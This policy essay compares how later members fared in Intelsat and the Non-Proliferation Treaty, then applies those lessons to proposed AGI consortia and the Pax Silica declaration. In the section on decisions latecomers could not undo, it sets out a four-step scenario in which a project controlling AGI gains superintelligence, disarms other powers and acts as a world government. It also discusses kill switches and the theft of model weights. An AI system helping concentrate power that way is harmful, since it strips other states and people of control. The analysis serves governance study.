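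The board of governors, which ran the system, still weighted votes by use. Important decisions needed either two thirds of the votes or the agreement of all but three governors. With 40% of the votes, the United States could always prevent a two-thirds majority. But the other 24 governors could pass a decision without it, so it needed three allies to block anything.

The 40% cap helped small members more than it might appear to, because any votes above it were split equally among the other governors. If American use had earned 52% of the votes on a board of 25, the extra 12 points would have given each of the other 24 governors half a point. The vote of a group of five members, each with the minimum share of 0.05%, would have tripled from 0.25% to 0.75%.

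The assembly gave every state one vote, but outside a few subjects it could only make recommendations. So later members gained formal equality mainly in the body with less power over satellites and money.

### Why Washington accepted

An agreement could take effect only if members holding two thirds of the quotas joined it. The United States held more than half, so no agreement could take effect without it. The United States must therefore have preferred the new terms to keeping the old ones.

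Washburn thought Comsat's managers understood that the organisation had to change as more countries joined. They also expected traffic elsewhere to grow faster than American traffic, so the American share would shrink whatever they signed. But he remembered that Comsat's chairman, James McCormack, seemed to regard the outcome as a personal defeat.

The American government also had political reasons to want a large membership, since it had set up Intelsat partly to win over developing countries in the Cold War. An American majority was harder to defend to those countries while the Soviet Union was offering them equal votes in Intersputnik, although no record proves that the offer changed anyone's mind. In the bargaining formula, *g* was large and stayed large as the club grew, because each new country also gave existing members another country to call.

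Europe could offer money for the space programme that would follow the Apollo moon landings. President Richard Nixon had instructed the State Department and NASA to seek foreign contributions, especially from Europe. European governments wanted a promise of American launches in return, since they could contribute more easily if they stopped developing their own rocket. In *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs*, Johnson told Comsat's president in January 1971 that he hoped to satisfy both sides by having the United States promise to launch a European regional satellite if two thirds of Intelsat's assembly found that it would do the system no significant harm.

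That plan could have given later members real influence over European satellites. By then most members had joined late, and with 79 members voting, 27 could have blocked a two-thirds majority. But the final treaty made the assembly's findings only recommendations, and Washburn recalled that the negotiators argued for a long time over penalties and agreed on none. A state could therefore launch a regional system even if the assembly objected.

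Europe and Japan, both founders, seem to have influenced the result more than the later members did. According to Washburn, Europe led the push for regional systems, and France was the most difficult delegation throughout. France had wanted Intelsat only to coordinate three regional systems. Japan and Australia offered the compromise that broke the deadlock. Malaysia and New Zealand lost to Europe on regional systems.

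Developing countries' clearest gain was their seats on the board. Washburn thought they felt well represented at the end, though he had an interest in remembering the deal as fair. Small countries had pressed for years for more than token shares, and the United States had already suggested in June 1968 that any five members could share a seat. Later members' numbers probably mattered more than their arguments, because with so many members it was becoming hard to justify an organisation run by one American company, and the new treaty needed the approval of two thirds of member states.

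Events partly confirmed Malaysia's fear. Regional systems began to compete with Intelsat in the 1980s, and fibre-optic cables did so in the 1990s. Competition lowered prices in rich countries, and poor countries got lower prices too because Intelsat could not charge customers different rates. But rich countries then had less reason to support Intelsat, and the members privatised it in 2001.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995

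The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, divides its members into two classes. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may have nuclear weapons because they tested them before 1967. All other members promise never to acquire them. In return, Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, without a deadline. France and China joined in 1992 on the same terms as the other nuclear states, so a member's rights depend on whether it tested a bomb before 1967, not on when it joined.

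Some non-nuclear states were unwilling to accept such a bargain permanently, so the treaty provided for a conference after 25 years. According to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *The 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference*, the conference had to choose between continuing the treaty "indefinitely" and extending it for "an additional fixed period or periods". A majority of members would decide, with one vote each.

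On paper, this was far more leverage than Intelsat's later members ever had. All but five of the treaty's roughly 178 members were non-nuclear states. They could have renewed it for ten years at a time and made each renewal depend on disarmament since the last one. They did not have to threaten to end the treaty, which would have hurt them most because many relied on it to keep their neighbours from arming.

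According to Selezneva (2025), most non-nuclear states, the majority of them in the Non-Aligned Movement, at first opposed extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. They were unhappy with the lack of progress on disarmament and had high hopes for a treaty banning nuclear tests, which governments had begun to negotiate in January 1994. Indonesia and several others proposed extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty for successive 25-year periods instead.

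The United States campaigned hard to make the NPT permanent. *The Politics of NPT Extension* (2023), written before the conference but put online much later, judged that a simple majority was within reach if Washington and its allies kept up their diplomatic effort. It considered consensus unlikely, and a two-thirds majority possible only if the nuclear states made real progress on arms control. During the conference, Canada collected more than a hundred signatures for indefinite extension. Once a majority was secured, the non-aligned states could no longer credibly threaten to force a short renewal.

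States opposed to extending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) indefinitely could have forced a divided vote, weakening a treaty that depends on nearly universal support. The nuclear states therefore made some promises in return for consensus. *Delegate Perspectives on the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference* (Welsh, 1995) records that 175 countries agreed on 11 May to extend the treaty indefinitely. They also adopted political commitments, including a test-ban treaty by 1996, talks on ending the production of material for nuclear weapons, and continued efforts to reduce arsenals. In addition, they strengthened the five-yearly reviews and passed a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

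*A subtle call to greatness* argues that the American delegation "successfully outmanoeuvred" the others. That is probably part of the explanation, but many non-nuclear states had their own reasons to want a permanent treaty. American allies in Europe and Asia were under US protection and had little wish to see the treaty's future in doubt every few years.

The order of the exchange hurt the non-nuclear states because the extension was immediate and permanent, while the nuclear states were to keep their promises later. If they did not, the others had nothing left to withhold. Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has never come into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. Talks on weapons material have produced no agreement. The United States and Russia did cut their arsenals substantially after 1995, but mostly under agreements with each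 other.

### The reviews since 1995

| Review conference | Outcome | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Agreement, with 13 steps towards disarmament | |
| 2005 | No agreement | Disputes over earlier promises, Iran and the Middle East |
| 2010 | Agreement, with a plan of 64 actions | |
| 2015 | No agreement | The United States rejected a proposed conference on a Middle East zone |
| 2022 | No agreement | Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied |
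| 2026 | No agreement | The United States and Iran disagreed over a sentence about Iran |

*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the most recent conference ended on 22 May without a vote. The American delegation insisted on a statement that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, decided there was no consensus and did not put the text forward. He then asked for a procedural agreement on strengthening the review process, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

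There were other signs of weakness besides the dispute over Iran. The five nuclear states disagreed about much else, but they worked together to remove specific disarmament steps from the draft, which shrank from 13 pages to eight. Most of the other states kept in a call for nuclear states to ratify the test ban. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, describes the final draft as a very modest one that would have reaffirmed the decisions of 1995, 2000 and 2010.

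The reviews give non-nuclear states a regular chance to complain but little bargaining power. Decisions require consensus, so any nuclear state can block a demand, and if a conference fails, the treaty stays in force unchanged. Repeated failure might in principle make members less willing to keep their promises or even to stay in the treaty, and Viet called the third failure in a row disastrous. But of the 191 members counted in the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026), none has left except North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 and whose status other members still dispute. The next conference is due in 2031.

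### What separates the two cases

Intelsat's later members had a weaker formal position than the NPT's non-nuclear states but got a better result, so a set review date is not enough to explain the outcomes.

| | Intelsat, 1969–71 | NPT, 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to approve | Two thirds of members, holding two thirds of the quotas | A majority of members |
| What the privileged members would give up | Some control over a telephone business | Their nuclear weapons |
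| Were their privileges shrinking anyway? | Yes, as other countries' traffic grew | No, the 1967 cut-off date fixed them |
| What they wanted from the others | More members, and European money for space | A permanent treaty, if possible by consensus |
| What the others could do instead | Europe could build its own satellites, and perhaps rockets | Arm themselves, which few wanted to do |
| When the concessions took effect | Along with the permanent terms | After the extension, if at all |

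Three of these conditions look especially important. First, the founders have to be willing to make the concessions, since no number of votes was likely to make Russia or the United States disarm. Second, some of the members asking for change need a reasonable alternative. Europe had none in 1964 and was close to having one by 1970, which is a good argument for setting a review a few years after the founding, when others have had time to catch up. That timing would hurt them if the founders' lead were growing. Third, the founders should not get permanent terms until they have made their concessions. The non-nuclear states made the mistake of agreeing to permanent terms first.

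The British budget rebate supports the second and third points. Britain won it without a review date, by withholding its consent to a higher VAT ceiling. So members can change founding terms without a review date, and the NPT shows that having one doesn't guarantee change.

Comparing Intelsat with the NPT cannot show how much each condition matters, because the two differ on every row of the table. Perhaps the nuclear states would have refused binding steps even if the others had insisted on short renewals, and perhaps the United States would have given up its majority in Intelsat without any review clause, since its share was falling. The two cases are also imperfect evidence about latecomers, because many non-nuclear states were among the NPT's first members, and the most effective challengers in Intelsat were founders with small votes. In neither case did latecomers, without a dissatisfied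 founder on their side, force a change that the leading founder did not want.

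## What proposals for an AGI consortium offer later members

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes an "Intelsat for AGI" and includes a draft treaty in plain English. Later members could buy up to 23% of the project, but the United States would own 52% from the start. Intelsat's founders limited later members to 17% of the votes. MacAskill also posted the paper as *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026).

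MacAskill calls the note work in progress and does not currently plan to continue the research. He expects many of the details to be wrong, but gives them so that readers can judge whether such a project could work. His treaty is specific enough that we can read it much as Qin read the China Protocol and ask what a state that joined in, say, 2032 would give and receive. Other researchers have proposed looser designs. No government has adopted any of them.

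### Who gets which shares

MacAskill's proposed project would have nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share secret intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter for making advanced chips. He wants a few democracies to form a coalition before approaching Washington, because together they would have more leverage. Other countries would be invited after the deal. He admits that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks it may be the only feasible way to give anyone besides the United States a say.

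The eight smaller founders would together own 15%, and every founder would invest in proportion to its share. Later members could buy another 23% in stages, which would help pay for successive training runs. The remaining 10% would go to countries in *good standing*, a status that doesn't require membership. They would divide half of it equally and half in proportion to population.

Any country could apply, and so could the EU and companies worth more than $1 trillion. The draft treaty invites China by name. MacAskill left Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join, though Taiwan could buy shares later. He sets no limit on how much of the 23% one later member may buy, so China could buy all of it and own more than the eight smaller founders combined.

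In one respect these terms are much easier on applicants than those of the WTO or the EU, where a single member can hold up an application. Under the draft treaty, refusing a state that is willing to pay and follow the rules takes two thirds of the votes. The United States might hold that many alone at the start, but once other governments had bought enough shares, it could not keep out such a state by itself.

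The price could still keep states out. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and he wants the project's runs to be several times larger than they would otherwise be. If the project raised $1 trillion, a 1% share would cost about $10 billion, or $11 billion if buyers also had to cover the free 10%. He does not say who would set the price at each stage. If the project's value rose fivefold before the second sale, a state that had waited would pay five times as much for the same share, although it would take less risk.

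Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP (arithmetic operations) unless the project approved. They would also accept checks that their own models were not learning to automate AI research. In return, they would get a share of the profits, influence over decisions and the right to buy frontier chips, which the draft defines as Nvidia's H100 or better.

### What happens to states that stay out

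To be in good standing, a non-member must not have tried to train a model above the same threshold without permission, and must not have attacked a member, including by cyberattack. It could then buy access to the AI models the project chose to release and trade in AI products. Members would promise to give it a fair share of newly valuable resources and not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. But the draft lists the right to buy frontier chips only among the benefits of membership. States without good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

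A non-member in good standing would thus be bound by the training limit whether or not it had a vote on it. Norway pays to be in a similar position in the EU's single market, whereas these states would receive small shares in the project. If all 193 members of the United Nations qualified, India would get about 0.9% and Montenegro less than 0.03%.

MacAskill offers these benefits partly out of fairness and partly because states that gain from the project have less reason to race against it or steal its models. In Chan's model, by contrast, incumbents who want concessions withhold benefits from outsiders until the outsiders sign. MacAskill seems to care more about discouraging rival projects than about attracting members, but the restriction on chips gives states in good standing a strong reason to join.

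A two-thirds vote would also be needed to decide whether a non-member is in good standing. MacAskill does not explain what status a country would have if neither side reached two thirds. This could matter a great deal for China, because the United States could block a finding that China was in good standing and might exclude it from AI trade without the support of any other member. It is also unclear whether training runs from before the treaty would count against a country.

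### What a later member's votes could decide

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. The draft treaty lists the exceptions. Besides membership and good standing, they are:

- choosing the company that develops AGI;
- limits on the values and rules that developers train into it;
- deploying a model;
- releasing a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model;
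- transferring intellectual property to private companies;
- enforcing the agreement;
- amending the treaty.

The list does not include changing the 10²⁷ threshold, so the United States could apparently change it alone. It also does not include approving a member's request to train a larger model, so the United States could perhaps refuse a later member's request and approve one from an American company.

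MacAskill's main text requires major decisions to have two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The draft treaty includes only the requirement for two thirds of the votes.

Companies and individuals that buy shares get no vote. MacAskill does not say whether the free 10% carries votes, but the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only, which suggests that the free 10% does not. The percentages in this table are calculated from his share allocations, not quoted from him, and assume that shares without votes are excluded from the total.

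| Who buys the 23% | Does the free 10% vote? | United States | Other eight founders | Later members | States in good standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | Yes | 52.0% | 15.0% | 23.0% | 10.0% |
| Governments | No | 57.8% | 16.7% | 25.6% | 0% |
| Companies | Yes | 67.5% | 19.5% | 0% | 13.0% |
| Companies | No | 77.6% | 22.4% | 0% | 0% |

In the first row, the founders together have 67% of the votes and need 66.7%, so if they all agree, they can pass anything without other states' support. But if an average smaller founder, with 1.9%, dissented, the rest would need about 1.5% from other states. A later member with 2% could then ask for something in return for its support. As at Intelsat, later members would have the most influence when a founder was dissatisfied.

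In the second row, even that influence could disappear. The voting shares add up to 90 points, so a major decision needs 60. The United States has 52 and, under MacAskill's main text, also needs the support of five other founders. If the eight other founders hold equal shares, those five add 9.4 points, bringing the total to 61.4 without any votes from later members. Later members' votes would matter only if the founders' shares were unequal and the United States relied on small founders with less than 8 points between them.

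The draft treaty would give later members more power, because it leaves out the test on founders. The United States would need 8 more points in the second row and 14.7 in the first. Later members would have 23 points in both cases, so they could supply the missing votes even if all eight smaller founders voted no. The United States could then bargain with whichever group asked for less. The omission is probably a mistake, since MacAskill wanted the rules for major decisions to place real limits on American power.

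Sales to companies would help the United States most. It would pass the test on votes alone if companies bought all 23%, as it would before any of the 23% was sold. If the free 10% carries votes, governments would have to buy more than 1 point of the 23 to bring the United States below two thirds. If it doesn't, they would have to buy more than 11. The smaller founders therefore have a reason to want later members to be governments and to join early.

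Later members would have little protection once they had joined. The founders could amend the treaty without them, since the founders would always have two thirds of the votes if they voted together. In the EU, by contrast, every member has to ratify a treaty change. Only countries with more than 1% of the investment would get a seat on the board of governors, so at most 22 later members could have one. Taken literally, the rule might also exclude a small founder such as New Zealand.

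Some of the founders' power would not depend on votes. Half of the project's computing would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. In MacAskill's main text, the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches that could shut down the data centres. If technically feasible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and decrypting them would require two thirds of the founders to agree. These measures are meant to stop the United States from taking control of everything once AGI exists. A later member with the same fear would have to rely on the founders to use their switches.

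### The interim clause

MacAskill proposes that all of these terms be interim. Members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

Much therefore depends on what counts as AGI. MacAskill's definition requires an AI system, or several together, to do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. He notes that some people use the term for something much less capable. Greg Brockman's remark that GPT-6 Astra had reached AGI would not be enough to start the clock. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived, but MacAskill does not say who would appoint its members. If appointing them were an ordinary decision, the United States could choose them alone and so have some control over when the clock started, though 2045 would remain the latest date.

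Unlike Intelsat's interim agreement, the clause does not specify who would call a conference or whether the old terms would stay in force if the conference failed. It also does not set the majority that new terms would need. If permanent terms needed the same two-thirds majority as an amendment, the United States could block any it disliked. If the interim terms expired without being replaced, the members might have no agreement, but the United States would still have half of the project's data centres on its territory.

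The timing may be the biggest problem for later members. Intelsat's founders renegotiated when Europe was close to building its own satellites. Under MacAskill's plan, other states would have spent years under a training limit, so they would probably be further behind than Europe was when the talks began. Counting the deadline from the arrival of AGI does have an advantage, because states that settled permanent terms earlier would be guessing at what the technology could do. MacAskill also wants the project to avoid locking in major decisions. A compromise would be to hold one review at a fixed date and another after AGI, but his draft has only one deadline.

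### Three other designs

Three other proposals treat later arrivals differently. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) suggests giving a single organisation, open to all nations, a monopoly on advanced AI. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) recommends that outsiders buy shares in the companies that build AGI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, which the United States and China would run at first, to stop the development of superintelligence instead of sharing it.

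Only MAGIC fits the definition of an AGI consortium, since governments would not have to own the companies in Bostrom's proposal and the halt agreement would not involve building anything. But all three proposals contain terms for states that did not write the rules.

| Proposal | Who may join | Price | Vote | States that refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Nine founders, then any country; companies may invest | Shares, plus a limit on training | In proportion to shares, with at most 23 of 100 points for later members | Some benefits if in good standing; otherwise no AI trade |
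| Hausenloy and colleagues | All nations | A ban on advanced AI training at home; contributions unspecified | Unspecified | No advanced AI chips or equipment to make them |
| Bostrom | Anyone who can buy shares | The market price | Depends on the class of share | No automatic penalty, but the United States could restrict exports |
| Scher and colleagues | All states | Monitoring of chips; limits on training and research | The United States and China decide by consensus | No AI chips; sanctions, sabotage or attack if they pursue superintelligence |

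### MAGIC's open door

Hausenloy and colleagues imagined that powerful states such as the United States and China would start MAGIC with some initial supporters, but would have to promise early and credibly that every other nation could take part. Members would ban training above a computing limit. The suggested limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, is a thousandth of MacAskill's. MAGIC would first work on narrow scientific problems, such as medical research, and share the results with members. It would move on to general-purpose systems only if they seemed safe enough.

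Open membership would not mean equal access. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested broad participation in the ban but narrow participation in the most advanced research, because they worried that a large, international staff would make secrets hard to keep. MAGIC would select its scientists for expertise and security as well as for international balance, and would check research carefully before sharing it even with members. A state that joined late might therefore get new medicines but have none of its scientists in the laboratory. The proposal includes no voting rule, so we can't tell whether a late member could change these terms.

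Miotti's *Taking control* (2025), first written for Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, gave more detail on how to bring states in. States that joined would get access to MAGIC's technical expertise, while those that refused would face export controls on advanced hardware and perhaps sanctions. The members would meet at least once a year and could discuss changes to the limit on training. These meetings would give later members a more regular chance to raise complaints than MacAskill's single deadline would. Miotti hoped that most of the major AI powers would sign a treaty within a year of the summit, but they did not.

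### Buying in without a treaty

Bostrom argued that new international organisations take a long time to set up and may not be able to run a competitive AGI project. As of mid-2025, he knew of no international organisation that ran one. Property law already exists, so outsiders could start buying shares at once. He would encourage rivals of the United States to invest too, perhaps with a cap of around 20% for any one country.

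Owning shares would not necessarily bring much control. Bostrom suggested, as an illustration, that Class A shares might have one vote each, Class B shares ten and Class C shares a thousand. If a company issued 900 A shares, 90 B shares and 10 C shares, and each share earned the same profit, the A shares would earn 90% of the profits but have only 7.6% of the votes, while the C shares would have almost 85%. A country that bought 20% of the company in A shares would have 1.7% of the votes.

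The better shares could also come with political conditions. Bostrom suggested that only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI might be able to buy B and C shares, with C shares perhaps going to key parties as founder shares. The United States could offer C shares to countries that helped it restrict exports to its rivals. These conditions would work like accession terms, even without a founding treaty.

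If the company were American, the United States could still block its products or stop it from developing more advanced models, and would collect most of the tax on its profits. Bostrom acknowledged that other governments might prefer an "Intelsat for AGI" for this reason, and because a partnership of governments might seem more legitimate. To reassure investors, he suggested that American leaders promise not to seize the company, and that a group of countries share the power to shut down its data centres. Latecomers could in principle join that group, whereas in MacAskill's plan only the founders have kill switches.

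Bostrom's main argument that his model is fair relies on the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. He estimated it at 0.90–0.92 for share ownership worldwide and 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and no one else. But this only compares his model with a purely American project. A consortium that gave even a small share to every country in good standing might spread ownership more widely than the stock market does, especially among people too poor to invest. Bostrom expected people in poor countries to have very little influence.

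### Joining a treaty that two states control

In the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, the members of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would fund the regular budget, so cost would not keep any state out. Every other member would have to declare any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and let inspectors monitor them. It would also have to ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and some kinds of AI research. For training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, it would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors.

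The council would act only by consensus. It could invite other members to join its debates but not to vote, and it could amend the treaty for all members without the others' consent. Conferences every three years would let all members discuss how the treaty was working, much like the reviews of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they could not force the council to act. Scher and colleagues think the council might grow, but they leave its eventual membership to negotiation. Changing the governance structure requires an amendment, so either the United States or China could keep a new state off the council.

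A member that disliked an amendment could leave with a year's notice, but only after giving up its large groups of chips and its chip-making equipment, or making them permanently unusable. After leaving, it would have to do without them, and it would face the threat of sabotage or military action if it tried to build superintelligence. States that never joined would face the same threat, and members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips. Scher and colleagues argue that the treaty cannot allow exceptions because superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone. If they are right about the danger, even a state with no vote would benefit from the halt. They wrote in 2025 that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist.

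A state's importance to AI may count for little in these proposals. Taiwan's factories make most of the world's AI chips, yet MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by their proposed agreement and accept inspections without being a party, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China, by contrast, would help to write the agreement's rules, including its controls on those chips.

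## How much a late member of an AGI consortium could bargain for

No state has applied to join an AGI consortium, so we can only infer what Taiwan, India or Panama could get from one by looking at other clubs and the few AI agreements that governments have signed. Outsiders might accept almost any terms from a project with a monopoly on a technology that every economy needed. But the founders would need chips, customers and restraint from other states, and an applicant that could supply one of these would have some bargaining power.

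### Decisions that latecomers could not undo

In the bargaining formula, a latecomer's terms get worse only because more states have joined. With AGI, staying out could become more harmful each year even if nobody else joined. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, describes two dangers for states without frontier AI. A state that buys American or Chinese systems depends on a supplier that could copy its data, cut off its service or keep the best models for itself. A state that avoids those systems could fall behind in productivity, science and military power, and the gap could widen as AI speeds up its own development. States without frontier AI can now choose between competing sellers, but a monopoly would leave them with one.

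A later member would also find some early decisions hard to change. If a consortium published a model's weights, anyone could copy them, and a later vote could not undo the release. The goals that developers train into a model are easier to revise, because a later board could have the model retrained. But a new member could help bring that about only if the board still controlled the first version of the model and new members had enough votes to affect the board's decisions.

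MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) argue in *Thoughts on AGI and world government* that such decisions could determine far more than how one product behaves, because the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government.

1. If developers can make an AGI follow instructions reliably, the project must decide whose instructions it follows. The obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would then control the AGI and the systems that succeed it.
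2. If AI then speeds up AI research enough, AGI soon leads to superintelligence.
3. Superintelligence could let the project automate almost the whole economy, build an army quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up.
4. Unless other states act quickly, the project decides what happens next. It might hand power back, but that would be its own choice.

They present this as a possibility worth taking seriously. Its likelihood depends on how fast AI progress becomes, how long it lasts and how far one project can get without outside suppliers. The second step is the most doubtful, and it cannot be tested against the history of trade clubs. If all four steps hold, a state would have to join before AGI to have a secure say, because the founders could stop counting the vote of any state that joined afterwards.

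MacAskill and Hadshar also recommend fixed voting shares, because a country could otherwise gain votes by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. Intelsat's smaller members benefited from a system in which their votes could grow with their use of the satellites. Fixed shares would rule out gains of that kind.

Another of their arguments favours later members. They want several governments in charge so that no single leader can turn the project into an autocracy. Their simplified model gives each leader a 20% chance of wanting to, so the chance that four leaders all want to is 0.16%. The model treats the leaders as independent of one another, which allies rarely are. A later member adds to this protection only if the founders need its consent, so a small founder that fears Washington has a reason to give latecomers a real vote.

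### What founders would need from outsiders

Forethought points out that the United States depends more on its allies for AGI than it did for communications satellites. MacAskill and Hadshar think that other countries might get a leading state's model weights by threatening war or withholding essential chip-making components. They expect such pressure to work less well against a consortium, which would have more military power and fewer potential enemies, and could include the whole chip supply chain. A supplier would therefore have the most leverage while the founders were still assembling that chain.

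Founders also need to reassure outsiders, because a government that expected a foreign project to rule the world might steal the weights, neglect safety in order to catch up, or attack the data centres. MacAskill and Hadshar therefore want to offer non-members benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty. This reasoning gives bargaining power to states that could plausibly race, steal or attack. That includes China, which could do all three, but not Costa Rica.

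The assurances would be hard to make credible, because outsiders would need them most once the project was too strong for anyone to enforce them. The non-nuclear states faced a milder version of this problem after 1995, when they had agreed to make the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent but were still waiting for the nuclear states to disarm.

### A coalition of mid-sized economies

Outsiders could refuse hard terms more easily if they could build frontier models themselves. Abecassis and colleagues propose that *AI bridge powers* build them together. These are countries that have researchers, data and computing power, but not enough to keep up with the frontier alone. Their partnership would compete with American and Chinese developers, so it would not be an AGI consortium.

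Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so partners can share that cost, whereas the cost of running the model grows with the number of users. Abecassis and colleagues projected that a leading training run would cost about $0.5 billion in 2025 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and that a leading computing cluster would cost $20.6 billion by 2028. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equal to 79,000 H100 chips, compared with 231,000 for China and 1,079,000 for the United States. The EU planned five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027.

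These cost projections are at the low end. They are based on 2.4-fold annual growth, which would bring the cost of a training run to about $38 billion in 2030, whereas MacAskill expects a trillion-dollar run by the end of the decade. A group of rich countries could probably pay the first sum but not the second. The European laboratory EFAI has about €1 billion for its first phase.

The proposal also relies on bringing researchers home. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 either work outside the United States and China or originally came from other countries. That figure includes people who left long ago and may not return.

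Abecassis and colleagues answer several objections:

- *The partners cannot match American spending.* DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France had come fairly close to the frontier for less money, and a partnership could concentrate on reliability, which industries such as defence and health care need.
- *The project might fail.* It would still leave behind trained people, data and computing centres.
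- *Governments could use open-weight models, which anyone can download.* Some licences forbid military use, and governments may stop companies from publishing models that have become dangerous. States that only follow would also have to keep paying to catch up.

A 2025 estimate put the lag of open models at three months for some capabilities and more than six months overall. The gap was still clear in September 2026. *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, from Artificial Analysis, gave the leading model 58 on a combined index of tests. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* reported that the Chinese company Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for the best open model. The 12-point gap does not translate directly into months. The two runners-up among open models were also Chinese, so a state that relied on open models would need Chinese companies to keep publishing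 them. If China joined a consortium and accepted its limit on training, open models might stop improving.

The proposal's most serious weakness is that it assumes continued access to advanced chips, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge. American companies sell many of these chips, so Washington could cut off the coalition, which is meant to reduce dependence on the United States. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could in principle retaliate by withholding equipment or memory chips, but they would also hurt their own firms. The threat to build a rival would be useful mainly before a consortium restricted chip sales, and it would weaken as coalition members joined the consortium one by one. Abecassis and colleagues warn that latecomers to AI development risk lasting weakness.

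### How states joined Pax Silica

Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on AI supply chains from minerals to data centres, gives some evidence of how states behave when they join late. It has no monopoly and no jointly owned AI project, so it shows only what states do while they still have alternatives.

Seven countries signed Pax Silica in December 2025, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The Hudson Institute counts Qatar and the United Arab Emirates as the eighth and ninth. The EU joined in late June alongside Germany, the Netherlands and seven others, according to Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026). Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026) lists Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama among that month's entrants.

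The terms are light, with no fee, voting rule or penalty. The full text is in *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Signatories intend to cooperate on protecting sensitive technology and to take "complementary actions as appropriate" against unfair trade practices. They will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology.

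Some later signatories obtained assurances before they signed. The EU, a late applicant with a large market, gave up almost nothing on paper. It did not sign at the launch, when Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, spoke of "philosophical differences" with it over software and AI, according to Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China*. In March seven EU governments still had reservations. The Commission told them that Washington had confirmed there were no legal or financial obligations, according to Agence Europe's *Pax Silica no new date for green light from EU27*. The Commission also said that joining would not affect the EU's right to regulate or its own export controls. It planned to ask Washington to confirm that the EU could buy advanced chips without restrictions, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*.

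But the latecomers had less say in the next step. On 15 November, ten participants signed the San Francisco Declaration at a "Founders Retreat", according to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They agreed on what counts as sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, and planned five working groups.

| When they joined Pax Silica | Signatories | Signed in San Francisco? |
|---|---|---|
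| December 2025 | United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel | All seven |
| By February 2026 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates, India | All three |
| Before the EU | Greece, Finland, Sweden | None |
| June 2026 | EU, Germany, Netherlands, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan, Panama and others | None |

The others may have declined to sign, or may sign later. Still, the table weakens one argument for joining, which The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* describes as shaping the rules from inside. France had objected that the pact would colonise Europe. The Netherlands did not sign the text, whose definition of sensitive technologies covers the "means of production" for AI supply chains. That would naturally include the chip-making machines of the Dutch company ASML.

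Verfassungsblog argues that members could come to lose out by leaving, even without a binding treaty. There are plans for a $250 million minerals fund and a training programme with Stanford University, and companies may come to regard non-signatories as less reliable suppliers. It is too early to tell whether this has happened.

### What a chip-supply state could ask for

The Netherlands has the clearest leverage of any state outside the two AI leaders, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines. As an applicant, it could ask for a large share of the votes, guaranteed access to the models, a say over when the project shuts down, and compensation for lost sales to non-members. In MacAskill's plan, the Netherlands would be a founder but Taiwan would not.

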